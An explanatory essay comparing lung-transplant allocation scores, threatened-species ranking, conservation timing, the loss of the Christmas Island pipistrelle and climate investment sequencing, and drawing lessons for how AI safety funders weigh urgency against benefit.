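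The committee chose this balance after simulating several others. Total predicted deaths, before and after transplant, were only modestly different whether patients were ranked by benefit alone or by benefit and urgency equally. They were clearly higher when urgency had about 1.7 times the weight of benefit, and when urgency was the only factor. This fits the earlier comparison of two projects, where loss from delay determined the order only if both would eventually get done. There aren't enough lungs for every patient, so the size of the benefit matters more than the loss from delay.

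### What happened after 2005

Lungs reached patients faster under the new lung allocation score. In the first few weeks, hospitals accepted half of all lungs within five offers, compared with twelve a year earlier. MDedge's *Lung Allocation Score Boosts Organ-Use Efficiency* reports 1,189 transplants in the first nine and a half months, about a fifth more than the 995 in the same period a year before. The score may not explain all of the improvement, because comparing two years doesn't allow for changes in the number of donors.

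The effect on deaths is harder to judge. Average waiting times fell and recipients were sicker, but waiting-list mortality later rose slightly. Egan and colleagues had predicted that this might happen even if the score worked, because hospitals could start listing critically ill patients who previously had no chance of getting lungs, and some of them would die waiting. Several studies cited in *Lung Transplantation in Patients with High Lung Allocation Scores in the US* also found lower survival after transplants among patients with scores of 50 or more. But many of these patients would have died very soon without a transplant, so whether they should have had lower priority depends on how the time they gained compares with the time someone else would have gained from the same lungs.

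The score worked less well for patients whose risk was hard to measure. People with pulmonary arterial hypertension, or high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, continued to get fewer transplants than other patients, and their waiting-list mortality increased. *Lung Transplantation for Pulmonary Arterial Hypertension* suggests that the score significantly underestimated their risk. The original designers knew that the national database lacked some heart measurements that predict death from this disease, and a revision in 2015 added others. A ranking of AI safety projects could similarly underestimate the urgency of work without a public deadline, such as briefing an official before they make up their mind, compared with work that has one, such as responding to a consultation.

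The network also tried to leave out anything that patients or doctors could easily manipulate. This is harder for AI safety funders, because the people who can best judge whether an opportunity to act is ending are often the ones asking for money.

### The score that replaced it in 2023

In March 2023 the network switched to a Composite Allocation Score. The national policy gives its parts these weights:

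| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant | 25% |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25% |
| Access, mainly extra priority for children | 25% |
| Biological disadvantages, such as a rare match or unusual height | 15% |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10% |

The new lung allocation score gives equal weight to urgency and survival after the transplant, whereas the old score counted urgency twice. It also counts survival over the first five years after the transplant instead of the first year. Under the old score, someone who would live for twenty years with new lungs could not score higher than someone who would live for only one. Its designers had tried a two-year period and found almost the same ranking, but a much longer period could have changed the ranking.

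Lung allocation used to rank patients by geographic zone before score, so a patient just outside a zone ranked below everyone inside it, however ill they were. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, explain that a points system removes such hard boundaries and makes it clearer how much each factor counts. They also tried to estimate the weights implied by past allocation decisions. A grant-maker could do the same with its own past decisions, and might find that it gives deadlines more weight than it intended, though most funders make too few comparable grants to estimate the weights precisely.

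It is too early to judge the new score fully. *Transplant Access, Waitlist Outcomes, and Survival Among Candidates With Lung-Liver Listing Intent* cites early national analyses in which the score improved access for some previously disadvantaged groups, including patients who need more than one organ.

### Which species to save first

Conservation agencies have far more threatened species than they can afford to protect. In 2006 New Zealand's Department of Conservation had NZ$32 million a year for about 2,000 of them. The usual advice was to rank species by how endangered and how valuable they were. Joseph, Maloney and Possingham (2009), in *Optimal allocation of resources among threatened species*, objected that this ignores the cost of helping a species and the chance that the help will work. They proposed ranking projects by

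benefit × chance of success / cost

where the benefit is the improvement in the species' chance of survival. An agency can also multiply by the value it places on the species. Here are two invented projects:

| | Species F | Species G |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival without the project | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of survival if the project works | 70% | 90% |
| Benefit | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the project works | 50% | 90% |
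| Cost | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Expected benefit per $1 million | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Species G comes first, although species F is in far more danger and would gain twice as much from a successful project. The danger to a species counts only to the extent that the project can reduce it.

Joseph and colleagues applied the method to 32 species. The budget covered 16 projects when they valued every species equally, but only 11 when they valued some species more. The formula shows the agency how many projects it would give up by favouring some species, but it can't determine whether that is worthwhile. New Zealand's government adopted the method, and New South Wales later used it to rank projects for 368 species.

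Like the importance, tractability and neglectedness score, this formula has no term for timing. Suppose the agency has $2 million a year, so it can't pay for both projects at once. In a year's time, a successful project for F would raise its chance of survival only to 20%, while G's prospects would be unchanged. Helping F first gives an expected benefit of 0.30 + 0.27 = 0.57. Helping G first gives 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.32. The project for F should therefore go first despite its lower score, provided the agency can count on next year's money.

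### How long to study before acting

Conservationists often have to protect land before they know exactly which land matters. *Delaying conservation actions for improved knowledge* (Grantham, Wilson and colleagues, 2009) used the Protea Atlas, a decade of records of South African flowering shrubs, to simulate starting protection after different amounts of surveying. Waiting more than about two years led to a loss of species, because habitat destruction outweighed the benefit of better information. Detailed records also seemed to work no better than rough habitat maps.

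The best length of time depends on how fast the habitat is disappearing. Suppose planners can identify half of the important habitat today and would find more with each year of surveying, but can protect only what is still there:

| Years of surveying | Share they can identify | Protected if 2% disappears each year | If 10% disappears | If 30% disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
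| 1 | 70% | 69% | 63% | 49% |
| 2 | 80% | 77% | 65% | 39% |
| 3 | 85% | 80% | 62% | 29% |

With these invented numbers, planners should survey for at least three years if annual losses are 2%, survey for two years if they are 10%, and protect land immediately if they are 30%. The first year of surveying adds the most, so a short study is often worthwhile when a long one isn't.

The Wildlife Society's *When learning ends and action begins* describes a model in which researchers should spend less time learning when threats are high. The model was tested on koalas and on the northern abalone, a sea snail. In *Timing of Protection of Critical Habitat Matters*, Martin, Camaclang and colleagues (2017) calculated a deadline for starting to protect the abalone's habitat, whatever is still unknown, to keep the risk of extinction acceptable. An AI safety group could set a similar deadline for research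 into a policy proposal, though it would have to guess how quickly it was losing its chance to influence the policy.

Waiting can also be right for conservation. *Waiting can be an optimal conservation strategy, even in a crisis discipline* examines forests in South Australia and Paraguay where past clearing has left some birds likely to die out slowly unless people restore their habitat. In both places, the best plan included a long delay before any restoration. It achieved more, and sooner, than spending the money immediately, because the money grew in value through interest, learning or greater capacity. Whether to wait depends on whether that growth is faster than the decline, as it does with a patient philanthropist's savings.

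### A bat lost during a delay

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a bat that lived only on an Australian island in the Indian Ocean. It was still common in 1984. Surveys in the 1990s found a marked decline, and its numbers fell by more than 80% between 1994 and 2005. In 2006 scientists urged the environment minister to capture some of the remaining bats and breed them in safety.

Martin, Nally and colleagues (2012), in *Acting fast helps avoid extinction*, describe what followed. By January 2009 as few as 20 bats were left, and researchers predicted extinction by June without an immediate rescue. The minister recommended a trial with a similar species first, although people had known how to keep such bats for over 40 years. On 28 June an expert group he had set up recommended capture, and the government agreed on 1 July. In August the rescuers found one bat but couldn't catch it. A detector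 picked up the last call on 26 August.

In 2006 the government could have started a breeding programme, continued to research the threats, or openly given up on the bat. Instead, it in effect put off the decision. Giving up might have been defensible, since the money could have helped other species. Continued research might at least have helped other animals on the island. By delaying, the government paid for years of monitoring without using the results in time.

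Option value can't justify this delay, because holding bats in captivity would have kept more choices open. Waiting also made the rescue harder. The minister said afterwards that the bats had learned to avoid traps, according to Scientific American's *Last chance to save the Christmas Island bat fails*.

Martin and colleagues contrast the bat with the orange-bellied parrot. In March 2010 an analysis showed that the parrot would probably be extinct in the wild within three to five years. A recovery team of scientists, officials and conservation groups began to act within a day, wrote a plan within three weeks, and added 23 young birds to the captive population over the following year. Martin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to leadership, since governments trusted the parrot's team, while the scientists who knew the bat best had no authority to act.

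Two cases can't establish that. The parrot was much easier to help, because keepers had been breeding it since 1986 and already had about 170 birds. It is also more colourful, which may have helped it get attention. The researchers behind the study worked on both species, and they accept that the bat may have been beyond saving in 2006. Late action can also work. After the California condor population fell to 27, conservationists had captured every remaining bird by 1987, and by 2010 they had released 188 birds.

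The most useful recommendation is that recovery plans specify in advance which monitoring result will trigger which action. Groups that track AI progress could do the same. For example, a funder could decide now which result in tests of AI research ability will lead it to release money for emergency projects, and name the person who can approve the release. Otherwise the funder may spend the critical months discussing whether the evidence is strong enough.

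### Starting with expensive measures

Governments commonly compare ways to cut emissions by their cost per tonne of carbon dioxide. Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017), in *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, show why starting with the cheapest can be a mistake for long-lived investments such as clean power plants, public transport and insulated buildings. A country can't make all these investments overnight, and rushing raises their cost because skilled workers and factories are limited.

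Suppose a country has five years to convert ten power stations and two bus depots. Converting n of either kind in one year costs n² million dollars, and each conversion cuts emissions by the same amount.

| | Spread over five years | All in the last two years | Extra cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten power stations | 5 × 2² = $20 million | 2 × 5² = $50 million | $30 million |
| Two bus depots | 5 × 0.4² = $0.8 million | 2 × 1² = $2 million | $1.2 million |

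On the five-year schedule, a little extra work on power stations costs five times as much as the same amount of work on bus depots. But there are only two depots to convert, and a planner who shifted money to them based on cost per tonne alone would leave the country having to rush the power stations.

In the full model, a planner has to keep total emissions below a fixed limit at the lowest cost. Just before a sector runs out of emissions to cut, and at every earlier point, the best level of investment satisfies

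cost per tonne = carbon price + yearly change in the value of clean equipment

Early in a long transition, clean equipment can rise in value because having it now avoids rushed work later, so it makes sense to pay more than the current carbon price. Towards the end, little is left to convert, so the value falls and the planner should pay less. This is a reason to invest heavily now even if the carbon price is low today and will rise later.

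Vogt-Schilb and colleagues compared this model with a conventional one in which the planner can choose any level of emission cuts at any time. Both models covered seven sectors from 2007 to 2030, with the same emissions limit and total discounted cost.

| | Conventional model | Model with slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price per tonne | $17 | $18.60 |
| Spending in the first year | $100 billion | $300 billion |
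| Emissions cut in the first year | 12 billion tonnes | Less than 1 billion tonnes |
| Time to eliminate emissions from buildings | 5 years | 12 years |

Three times the spending produces less than a tenth of the immediate cuts, because most of the first year's money goes into a transition that takes many years. Anyone who judged the programme by its first-year results would think it had failed.

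In the same simulation, it was better to pay $25 a tonne in industry than $15 in buildings. Vogt-Schilb and colleagues attribute this partly to industry having more emissions to cut, but their inputs are 4.1 billion tonnes a year for industry and 6.0 billion for buildings. The result must therefore come mainly from the cost of converting industry, which they set about five times as high as for buildings. They present the simulation as an illustration rather than a recommended policy.

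The argument depends on costs rising when people rush. It would hold even if expensive technologies didn't get cheaper with use, as they explain in an article for VoxEU. It doesn't cover measures with immediate, short-lived effects, such as driving less, for which the carbon price is a good guide. For slow measures, they advise governments to plan backwards from the final goal. For instance, if a country wants every building insulated by 2050, the cheapest plan may involve large investments by 2020, according to Climate Adaptation Platform.

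Some AI safety work is similar. A government can't train a hundred AI inspectors in a month, however much it pays, but it could commission a report on inspection methods at almost any time. So it may be right to start hiring inspectors even when the report would do more good per dollar this year. But the climate result assumes every sector must eventually reach zero emissions. If the government will never pay for more than a few inspectors, the cost of rushing to train more later is irrelevant.

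An uncertain deadline also matters more for AI than for climate policy. A country that has converted half of its power stations has already cut emissions, but a partly built AI inspectorate may be unable to inspect anything. If transformative AI might arrive before the inspectorate is ready, the government should favour a version that is useful at each stage, such as a small team that can examine one company well.

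### Where the comparisons break down

Transplant services have thousands of similar cases to draw on. The first lung models used data from 5,109 people on the waiting list and 2,700 transplant recipients, and the policy called for new models every six months. For children under 12, there were only 131 patients and 43 deaths on the waiting list. The designers judged this too little data for a reliable score and kept ranking young children by waiting time. AI safety has far fewer than 131 comparable policy windows with known results, so nobody knows enough to set precise weights for a scoring formula.

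Doctors can also count how many patients die, though the evidence on whether MELD reduced waiting-list deaths is mixed. Nobody can observe how much a comment on an audit rule reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe, and a catastrophe that didn't happen leaves no record of which project prevented it. Conservation is a closer comparison. Agencies rely on experts' estimates of how much a project will help, and may have to wait decades to learn whether a species survives. Meanwhile, they can at least count animals and measure how much habitat is left. AI researchers measure how quickly capabilities are growing, but that doesn't show how quickly particular opportunities to act are disappearing.

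Lungs last only hours outside the body, so a transplant service must decide who gets them now and can't save them for a better use later. Researchers can't save their time either, so lung allocation offers some guidance on which project a team should do next. It offers almost none on how much money a funder should save, because a transplant service doesn't face that choice with lungs.

Transplant medicine also differs from AI safety funding because part of the case for treating the sickest patient first is fairness. The sickest patient has a claim to be saved even if someone else would gain a little more, whereas a research project has no such claim. AI safety funders should therefore weigh urgency only by what would be lost through delay, and they have no reason to copy the extra weight that the first lung score gave it.

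Scoring projects separately would also miss their effects on each other. One person's transplant doesn't change another's disease, but a federal AI law could make ten state campaigns pointless or show legislators what to copy. The New Zealand formula has a similar weakness if one programme, such as removing rats from an island, would help several species at once.

AI safety groups could still collect some of the missing data. If a group gives a window a 40% chance of closing within a year, it will usually know a year later whether the window closed. After fifty such forecasts, the group could check whether about 40% of the windows it rated near 40% had closed, and whether its staff tend to exaggerate urgency. This would help groups estimate closing probabilities, which are now mostly guesses, but would be little help in judging how valuable each opportunity was.
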